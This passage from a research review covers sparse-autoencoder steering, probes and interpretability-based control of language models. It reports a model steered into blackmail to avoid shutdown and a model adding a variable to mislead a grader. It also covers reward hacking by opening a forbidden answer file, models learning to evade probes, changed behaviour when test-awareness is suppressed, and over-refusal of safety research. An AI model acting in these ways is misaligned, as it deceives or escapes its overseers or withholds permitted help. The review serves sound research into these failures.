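The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. The supervised methods could learn from up to 144 examples for each concept, while the basic SAE method had only a label from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. If the label was wrong, the judge looked for a concept that the feature might not promote. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect these labels, which tend to describe single words and miss abstract ideas.

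Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. SAEs then scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original results. Their own SAEs had already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, so filtering raised the scores by 86% and 21%, less than the two- to threefold improvement they describe. The filter also drops concepts whose features fall below the threshold, while the averages for the other methods cover all the concepts. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07.

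### A rebuttal that depends on labelled data

The title of *Steering LLMs?* continues with the claim that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". In it, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Their method works as follows:

1. For every post, compute the share of tokens on which each feature is active. The feature predicts a tag, such as "baseball", if this share is above a threshold.
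2. Compare the predictions with the real tags, using an F1 score adjusted for how common each tag is. Ignore tags with fewer than 50 posts.
3. Discard features with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.
4. Clamp each feature at strengths from 100 to 575 and choose the best strength for that feature, testing it on separate responses.

On Gemma 2 9B, features from several of the eleven sites steered about as well as LoRA, which had scored roughly 0.6 in the AxBench results. Prompting was still better overall, although the SAE features nearly matched it at getting the concept into the text.

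The match with LoRA is uncertain because Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with published LoRA scores for other concepts and did not train LoRA on the new ones. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so the new concepts may be easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

The result still supports the complaint about AxBench's labels, but it also weakens the main attraction of SAEs, which is that they find concepts without labelled data. The features came from unsupervised training, but finding out which ones to use took thousands of human tags. Because the method keeps only the 50 best-matching pairs, it shows that some features steer well, but not that a user who starts with a particular concept will find a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production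 than in research.

Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. Features chosen purely by when they activate still steered well, which complicates the division between input and output features. AxBench had found no benefit from choosing features by detection, possibly because it ranked them by their single strongest activation in a text, which favours features for individual words. Ranking by the share of active tokens favours features that stay on throughout a discussion of a topic such as baseball, and these may be closer to representing the topic.

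### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

If good labels help, SAEs whose features are easier to label might be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well a feature's label predicts which new passages activate it, and followed AxBench to score steering.

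The two rankings had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.298. This measure is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance.

The correlation varied greatly with sparsity. Among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, $\tau$ was 0.54. It fell to 0.18 at 160 and 320 active features and was slightly negative at 520 and 820, though only the result for 50 was clearly different from zero. The correlation also compares whole SAEs, so researchers cannot use it to predict whether the more interpretable of two features in one SAE will steer better.

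Wang and colleagues then tried a new way of selecting features. For the $k$ most likely next tokens, they compute

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

with and without the feature turned up, and prefer features that change $C_k$ the most in either direction. Unlike the output score, this ignores which tokens become more likely, so it needs no list of expected words.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
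|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in $C_k$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The reported average improvement over the output score is 52.52%, but the scores in the table differ by only 13% to 41%. The group of features that steered best was chosen from several tested for each SAE, which could make the gains look larger than they would be on new concepts.

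After selection, the correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering was −0.07, not clearly different from zero. Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that interpretability stops mattering for the best steering features. The result shows only that interpretability does not predict how much selection helps. It could still predict how well the selected features steer, because an SAE that steers badly at first has more room to improve.

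### Coffee, coffins and "we"

Ronge and colleagues used public sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features each, and found that only some features behaved as their labels suggest. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up made the model name coffee as its favourite drink, and turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about a Brazilian crop.

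A layer-29 feature labelled "references to coffee" in fact responded to the letters "coff". It was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee", and when Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The effect was consistent with the activations. Only the label was wrong, and a more accurate one would have made the effect predictable.

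In other cases, even the activations were a poor guide to a feature's effect. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" was active on "Racing Pigeon", but turning it up, at every strength tried, made the model give the American robin as an example of a bird. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee" but had different effects. Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee features within layer 18, using words chosen to suit each label. Only two of the five were the most active feature on the words chosen for them.

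The researchers picked these examples, so they do not show how common such failures are. Some may also be due to chance. With a tennis feature at strength 1, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and at strength 2 it changed to tennis. The experiments sampled the model's text with one fixed random seed, and a small disturbance can change a sampled answer even if it has nothing to do with tennis.

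A feature's effect may also change with steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered features labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself. The text switched to a contemplative voice in a small Qwen model and to a collective "we" in Gemma 2 2B. They also found that the model could do without any one of three features, but suppressing all three reduced its answers to unrelated tasks to placeholder text. Testing these features individually would have missed their importance.

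### The same feature in different contexts

The effect of removing a feature in one context may not predict its effect in another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. The runs with and without a feature both used the SAE's reconstruction, so they differed only in that feature. Few features pushed the output in a consistent direction across contexts.

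Some features can be expected to do the same job each time without having a fixed effect on any word. For example, if a feature helps the model copy the word that followed an earlier phrase, removing it should lower the logit of whichever word followed the phrase in that prompt. Hoang and colleagues call such features pointer-like, and found that their effects were mostly diffuse. Features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these usually still spread over several directions. A feature can therefore be important to the model and have a clear meaning without being a reliable way to control the output.

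### Predicting strength and side effects from the dictionary

Testing every feature at many strengths takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict from the SAE's weights which features will change behaviour. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the lowest strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary generally needed less strength. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.55. It was −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, and no stronger than −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. At the deepest layer tested in the 2B model, the relationship disappeared. In Qwen 3 8B, crowding predicted only whether a feature could reach the threshold at all. Even where crowding helped rank features by the strength they required,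 it could not predict the actual strength.

Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours, some of which promote the same behaviour. If so, the features that are easiest to steer may also have the most side effects, though the experiment did not measure side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small, where steering a more crowded feature tended to disturb more features in a later layer (a correlation of 0.47).

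In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the size of a feature's direct effect on the logits predicted the number of disturbed features better than crowding did. Duan combined several such measurements to pick features expected to steer cleanly, then tested them on new text. In both GPT-2 and Llama, the chosen features had fewer side effects than those predicted to be messy, but their effects were more consistent only in GPT-2.

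The consistency score may be the more important result. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature's effect in one context and its average effect. Even the features chosen as clean scored only about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.6 in GPT-2 and nearly 0.9 in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Model size may not be the cause, because the layers and SAEs also differed, but success in very small models is weak evidence about larger ones.

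### Downstream connections

A feature affects the output partly through later features, so its connections to them should help show what it does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary notes from Anthropic, tested this with cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features. Two features that respond to the word "green" were active on the same token of a question about the colour of grass. Both promoted "green" according to the logit lens, and both were most active on code that mentions the colour. Suppressing one changed the model's answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

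Their connections explained the difference. The first fed into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the second fed into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. The researchers therefore expected the second feature to matter when they asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

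Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group using different information about them. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
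|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Those passages and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The list of downstream features ranks connections by their weights and by how often the connected features are active together. The improvement is modest and was measured on ten groups, but the usual descriptions did little better than guessing. The groups were deliberately difficult, since their members had to look alike.

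The same note contains one of the few examples from a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally refuses to take part in a simulated test where it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one connected to features for acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Turning up that feature made the model use blackmail, and turning up the others did not have this effect.

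Of the feature properties researchers can measure, the effect of a trial adjustment on the next token has the most support as a guide to steering. Using it improved AxBench scores in studies by two separate groups, although it helped much less when the labels were already good. It works partly because the trial is a small causal experiment. Downstream connections are the most promising guide that needs no intervention. Crowding can help researchers estimate how strong an adjustment must be, but it is little help in predicting which behaviour will change.

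Almost all the measurements come from open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, many of them from the Gemma 2 family. The Haiku result shows that one feature can change a commercial model's behaviour in a safety-relevant test. But nobody has published how often such predictions succeed across many features and behaviours in a commercial model.

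## What it would take to turn an explanation into reliable control

In the desperation example, the feature that fed into features for acting on desperation was the one that made Claude Haiku 4.5 use blackmail. That is one successful test. Anyone who wants to rely on an explanation has to keep making predictions from it, try them on new inputs and find out what else each change does. The full process is a loop:

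1. Explain the behaviour by naming the parts of the model that cause it and how they do so.
2. Predict how much a stated change will alter the behaviour, and what it will leave alone.
3. Make the change, whether to the activations, the weights or the training data.
4. Measure the target behaviour and everything else that matters.
5. If the prediction fails, revise the explanation and start again.

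Revision matters because a first explanation can easily be wrong. With the rigged arithmetic tool, Anthropic at first suspected that Claude Opus 4.6 meant to deceive because features for deception were active, according to the model's system card. The attribution graph then pointed to a more innocent cause, the reuse of an earlier answer.

### What the loop requires

The parts named in the explanation must contribute to the behaviour in the original model (*causal validity*). A change to those parts must also be specific, meaning that it affects the target behaviour and little else.

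The explanation has to cover alternative routes to the same behaviour. Suppose that among 100 failures, 70 depend on route A, 20 depend on route B, and 10 can happen through either. Route A is active in 80 of the failures, so it might appear in 80 attribution graphs. But blocking it repairs only 70, because route B is enough to cause the other 10. Predictions about what an intervention will repair must also hold on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation.

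Finally, features have to keep their identity through retraining, because developers update their models. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Mistral 7B to be less harmful and found that the direction for harmfulness rotated by about 50 degrees. A probe fitted before the training still worked almost as well afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.84 instead of 0.87. A steering vector might become less effective, because the old direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.64 with the new one. Retraining the SAE causes a separate problem, since the new dictionary may not contain the feature at all.

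### Counting repairs and harm

Even a specific change can do a lot of harm if failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,000 requests, and a change repairs 90% of the failures but damages 1% of the other answers. It repairs 18 answers and damages about 10, so failures fall from 20 to about 12, a reduction of only about 40%.

In general, if a share $p$ of requests fail, the change repairs a share $a$ of the failures and damages a share $d$ of the rest, it helps on balance only when

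$$p\,a > (1-p)\,d .$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $d = 0.01$, the change does more harm than good when fewer than about 1.1% of requests fail. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a developer might accept ten needless refusals to prevent one dangerous answer.

Damage rates this low take many tests to measure. With Galeone and colleagues' best steering direction for invented names, the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions, or 1.8%. At that rate, the change in the example would damage 18 answers, as many as it repairs. But one error in 55 is also consistent with a true rate far below 1% or close to 10%. Even with no errors, it takes about 300 ordinary requests to show, with 95% confidence, that the damage rate is below 1%.

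A good detector can reduce the damage even if its direction is useless for steering. Suppose a probe flags 90% of the failures and 5% of the other requests, and the developer applies the change only to flagged requests. The change now repairs about 16 failures and damages 1% of the answers to the 49 wrongly flagged requests, or about half an answer on average. The real damage could be higher, because these requests probably resemble the failures.

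### How far published attempts have got

The following attempts each complete part of the loop:

| Attempt | Explanation | Change | What researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching in Claude Opus 4.6 | The model wrongly infers the user's native language | None described | Whether faulty training data exists |
| Persona vectors during training | A direction tracks a character trait | Add the direction during training, then remove it | The trait and general benchmarks |
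| Features as rewards | Activations indicate which claims are probably false | Train the model to correct or withdraw those claims | False claims, benchmarks, number of claims and overall quality |
| Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 | A direction tracks the suspicion of being tested | Subtract the direction during audits | Misaligned behaviour, suspicion and biology questions |

### Tracing a fault to the training data

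Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. An activation oracle and an SAE feature both pointed to Russian at the word "next", before "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations from their natural language autoencoder (NLA) mentioned the language well before the model used it.

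The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The finding confirmed their prediction about the data, but the case study ends without testing the effect of changing the data. That test would require correcting the examples, retraining the model and seeing whether the switching stops, while checking that the model still answers real Russian prompts in Russian. Without it, the faulty examples could be just one of several causes.

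It is also hard to say how much the explanation helped. Someone who saw Russian replies to English prompts might have searched the data for mismatched languages without it. In the audit of a model with a hidden motive, the pretraining data contained the incriminating documents. Agents that could search only that data did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help.

Anthropic's system card describes a similar case in which Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated a triangle's area as 24 but wrote 48. Training had wrongly rewarded 48. An attribution graph traced the error to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. The obvious remedy is to correct the training label, but again the card does not describe a retest.

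The card also reports that Opus 4.6 refused 14% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, down from around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models. In one of the remaining refusals, features for harmful requests were active on the user's prompt, which suggests that the model mistook the request for a harmful one. Anthropic does not say that findings like this produced the improvement.

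The later audit of Claude Mythos Preview also explained the model's behavior without intervening on it. Told not to use macros in a script, the model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, an aim the model's written output never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then studied grader awareness by steering Opus 4.6 in the odd-number experiment, so the intervention used a different model and a much simpler task.

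### Adding a trait during training so that the model does not learn it

A *persona vector* is the average difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it does not. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and also used them during training, a technique they call *preventative steering*. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which researchers add the vector to one layer at every token throughout fine-tuning and remove it before deployment.

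*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding a trait's vector during training can prevent the trait because the model no longer has to move in that direction to fit the data. Suppose the training data would push activations 3 units towards sycophancy. If researchers supply those 3 units themselves, the weights don't have to change to produce them, and removing the vector returns the model to its original level of sycophancy. If they add 5 units, training may adjust the weights to subtract 2, leaving the finished model less sycophantic than before. The explanation is limited to a direction that tracks the trait, and doesn't cover how the model computes the trait or why training on the data produces it.

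Fel and colleagues compared preventative steering with other methods on OLMo 3 7B, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. They measured sycophancy by how often the model changed its answer to a factual question when the user objected.

The cause was hard to find in the data. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the replies to be sycophantic, and these were more often among the rejected replies than the preferred ones. Using a sycophancy probe to remove 30,000 pairs made only a small difference. Fel and colleagues suspect the model learns from an overall contrast between the two sets of replies. The preferred replies mostly came from a large model that is over ten times as sycophantic as the small model that produced the rejected ones.

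Preventative steering did moderately well at keeping the benefits of DPO without the sycophancy. Filtering the data worked no better than slowing the training down, and neither did *inoculation prompting*, which asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts. The best method penalised the model for relying on the sycophancy direction $v$:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((z \cdot v)\,(\nabla s \cdot v)\big)^2\Big].$$

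Here $z$ is the activation and $s$ is the model's preference for one reply over the other. The first factor is how much of the direction is present, and the second is how strongly the preference responds to it. Training can bring their product to zero by reducing the second factor to zero, even if the direction stays in the activations.

The penalty kept sycophancy close to its pre-DPO level while retaining nearly all the benchmark gains, and it also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. A newly fitted probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly, so the model still represented it. This work goes further than the other attempts because the researchers made a change, measured its effect on sycophancy and its side effects, and repeated the test on other models. However, they still had only a likely explanation of how the data taught the model sycophancy.

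Extracting a persona vector also requires getting the model to show the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors at successive stages of OLMo 3's pretraining. At some stages extraction was impossible because the model's text was incoherent or did not express the persona.

### Using features as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce false statements by Gemma 3 12B. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's text and estimates which are false. The model then keeps, corrects or withdraws each suspect claim, and other probes score the result. Reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards.

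The headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims, but most of it does not come from the trained model alone:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its own text makes the model more careful afterwards | 35 |
| The corrections resolve false claims | 13 |

The largest part of the reduction depends on running the probes while the model writes and inserting corrections into the text. With the same kind of monitoring, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31% without extra training. The full system also generates 32 versions of each correction and uses the probes to choose among them.

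Prasad and colleagues checked for side effects unusually thoroughly. Benchmark scores changed little, although the score on one broad knowledge test fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Without inserted corrections, the model made about as many factual claims as before (63.4 per response, against 63.6), so it had not become more accurate by saying less. A language model comparing old and new responses rated the new ones better 50.9% of the time. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, so its mistakes could affect both. The researchers reduced this risk by checking many of its labels by hand.

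This is good evidence that activations contain a useful training signal, but it provides little evidence about why Gemma hallucinates, because the probes only have to predict which claims are false.

### Reducing the suspicion of being tested

During its audits of Opus 4.6, Anthropic subtracted directions for evaluation awareness from the model's activations to see how it behaves when it is less likely to treat a situation as a test. Anthropic used a strength of 0.1 times the typical activation length, which was roughly the highest that didn't cause strange output.

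Subtracting one of the four directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful system prompts. The other directions and random controls had much smaller effects. With that one direction subtracted, the model misbehaved more often than an ordinary Claude Opus 4.5 but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. In simulations that tested for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed close to zero.

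Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two explanations that Anthropic gives for the increase. Either the model is more willing to help with misuse in realistic situations than ordinary tests suggest, or it recognises misuse partly by suspecting a test, and steering disables that ability. Mowshowitz says it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to give the unsteered model misuse requests so realistic that it does not suspect a test. If it helps about as often as it did under steering, the first explanation is more likely.

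The reassuring results are also hard to interpret because the intervention was incomplete. On the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated suspicion from what the model wrote, but an activation oracle still detected signs of it in a fairly high share of transcripts. The low rate of blackmail therefore does not show how the model would behave if it had no suspicion.

### Why training against a probe can spoil it

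A probe that detects bad behaviour is useful for monitoring, but training a model to lower the probe's score can leave the behaviour unchanged. Suppose a model stores the harmfulness of its text in the first of two numbers, as $(h, 0)$, and the probe reads that number. If training penalises the score, the model can write less harmful text, or it can store the same information as $(0, h)$ and adjust its later layers to match, which reduces the score to zero without changing the text.

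Whether training pushes directly towards the second solution depends on how the score enters it. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{score} \cdot \nabla \log p(\text{text})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\,\text{score}(\text{text})\big].$$

The first part changes which texts the model writes, and the second changes how it represents a given text. Researchers can drop the second part by treating the score as an ordinary reward. They can also have a frozen copy of the original model read the text, so training cannot change the activations the probe scores. Prasad and colleagues did this, and their reward probes later worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's.

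Fel and colleagues compared these options by training Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to reach a target number, and a file it was told not to open contained the answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it opened the file in about 15% of attempts at first and in 100% within ten updates. Every version that penalised an internal score nearly eliminated this behaviour, and honest solutions rose to 96–98%.

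The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance, when gradients passed through the score, but stayed at 0.87–0.90 in the other versions. A newly fitted probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every version. The good behaviour also carried over to chess puzzles that the models had not trained on. The untrained model opened a forbidden file in 30% of these puzzles, and the penalised models in at most 0.4%.

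Results for harmful requests also depend on whether the probes stay fixed or are repeatedly refitted. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions, letting gradients pass through the probes in each. Fel and colleagues repeated the refitted version and compared it with a reward from a frozen copy of the model. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, and Fel and colleagues' models started at about 0.7.

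| Training signal | Harmfulness after training | Original probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe on the changing model | Stayed above 0.40 | Evaded |
| Refitted probe on the changing model | 0.16–0.19 | AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 or lower |
| Reward from a frozen copy of the model | 0.01 | AUROC 0.84–0.85 |

The less harmful models had other problems. With refitted probes, a model asked how to make a bomb gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, calling it a "bomb dish", and many other responses were garbled. With the frozen copy, the models refused 14–20% of safe requests, and much longer training led to repeated refusals and long moralising passages. Fel and colleagues' comparison on harmful requests also used only one training run per setting. But Libon and colleagues raised an honesty score for Qwen3-14B from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 while its answers stayed coherent, which suggests that such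 damage is not inevitable.

Mowshowitz (2025) called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique", arguing that models may learn to evade the tools without behaving better. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in February 2026 that researching such training is reasonable. Libon and colleagues agree with Nanda because a new probe could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty in their trained models about as well as before. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had also found that detection recovered with new probes. The original probe stayed useful after preference training but not after supervised fine-tuning. They could not tell whether the model had stopped producing toxic reasoning or had only stopped expressing it.

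The recovery of new probes offers limited reassurance, because fitting one requires labelled examples. In the arithmetic puzzle, the examples were attempts by the original model, and anyone could see whether it had opened the file. The test shows that the trained model's representations still distinguish the old attempts in which the file was opened from those in which it wasn't, but a probe might still miss a new kind of cheating. For hidden deception in a real model, there may be no reliable labels for fitting a probe.

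Keeping a second probe out of training may not solve this either. When Fel and colleagues trained against a probe at layer 19, the original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onwards. After 400 updates, the layer 19 probe ranked harmful answers below safe ones. In a vision model, removing all linear information about a picture's background from one layer left that information in a non-linear form. New linear probes did badly at that layer but could detect the background again two layers later. Developers who train on internal signals therefore need to keep testing their monitors, including those not used in training.

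### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether the way to control models better is to understand them more completely. Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a model's mechanisms as fully as possible. Its main attraction for safety is that a complete account could rule out hidden mechanisms, while probes and steering vectors can only detect or change properties that someone thought to look for.

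The ambitious aim has lost some prominent supporters. In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reported that the most ambitious version of the field Nanda had once hoped for was "probably dead". Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had disappointing results with SAEs that year, and described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Under this approach, researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if these fail. They can still explore out of curiosity, but with a time limit and a practical test at the end.

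*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. This supports trying simple methods first, but the Opus 4.6 results show that they are not always enough, since the same kind of steering left two explanations open.

Critics worry about the kind of research such tests favor. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability research needs extra resources but competes with methods that don't, so only work that does well on the chosen measure will survive, even if it produces little understanding. A reader's comment on the DeepMind post adds that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's theories would change the world, especially before the theories existed. These examples show that research without a practical plan can be valuable,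 but not that it usually is.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, take a position between the two. They call a finding actionable if it leads to a decision outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. They judge a finding by how precisely it specifies an action and how well researchers have tested that action. By this standard, the language-switching case is concrete because it identifies data to correct, but it is weakly tested. Orgad and colleagues want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, and checks that the model keeps its unrelated abilities. They accept that exploratory work is valuable, and cite the researcher David Bau's argument that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful.

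Orgad and colleagues also give examples of success. Research on how transformers copy earlier patterns influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of language model, and grandmasters learned new ideas from concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero. Orgad and colleagues concede that such cases are a small fraction of the literature and that many lines of research still lack evidence that they beat the alternatives.

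### Whether control needs a full explanation

Prompting and fine-tuning change models' behaviour without any explanation of the mechanism, and on AxBench, prompting beat every method that changes activations. Control therefore does not always require a full explanation. A developer who can recognise the unwanted behaviour and collect good examples of the desired behaviour should usually start with prompting or fine-tuning.

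They work less well when the examples do not distinguish the right solution from a wrong one. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. In their training data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, and no other patient had one. The classifier could therefore get every training example right by detecting the drain. On the group of patients where it did worst, its accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data.

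A language model then looked through SAE features for cues that were not evidence of the disease. It had no labels showing which images contained drains, but found features for drains, other medical equipment and the edges of images. Penalising reliance on these features matched or exceeded the result from balanced data. The test set had only 100 patients, and the classifier is a small vision system, so this is weak evidence about large language models. But it shows how a partial explanation can provide information that the training examples lack. The researchers needed to know which cues the classifier was using and that those cues were irrelevant, but not how it computed everything else.

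Internal signals can also help when examples are scarce. With few examples, Libon and colleagues' probe training reduced Mistral 7B's harmfulness more than DPO did at the same level of general ability. The two performed about equally well with 5,000 pairs of examples.

How much of an explanation a developer needs depends on the change and on what they want to claim about it. A direction and thorough tests may be enough to reduce a known failure on familiar kinds of request. Predicting what happens when someone edits one step of a computation requires an explanation that includes that step and whatever could compensate for it. A developer who wants to claim that a model has no hidden way of producing a dangerous behaviour would need to know all the routes to that behaviour. Neither a successful steering experiment nor a fine-tuned model's good test results can reveal them all.
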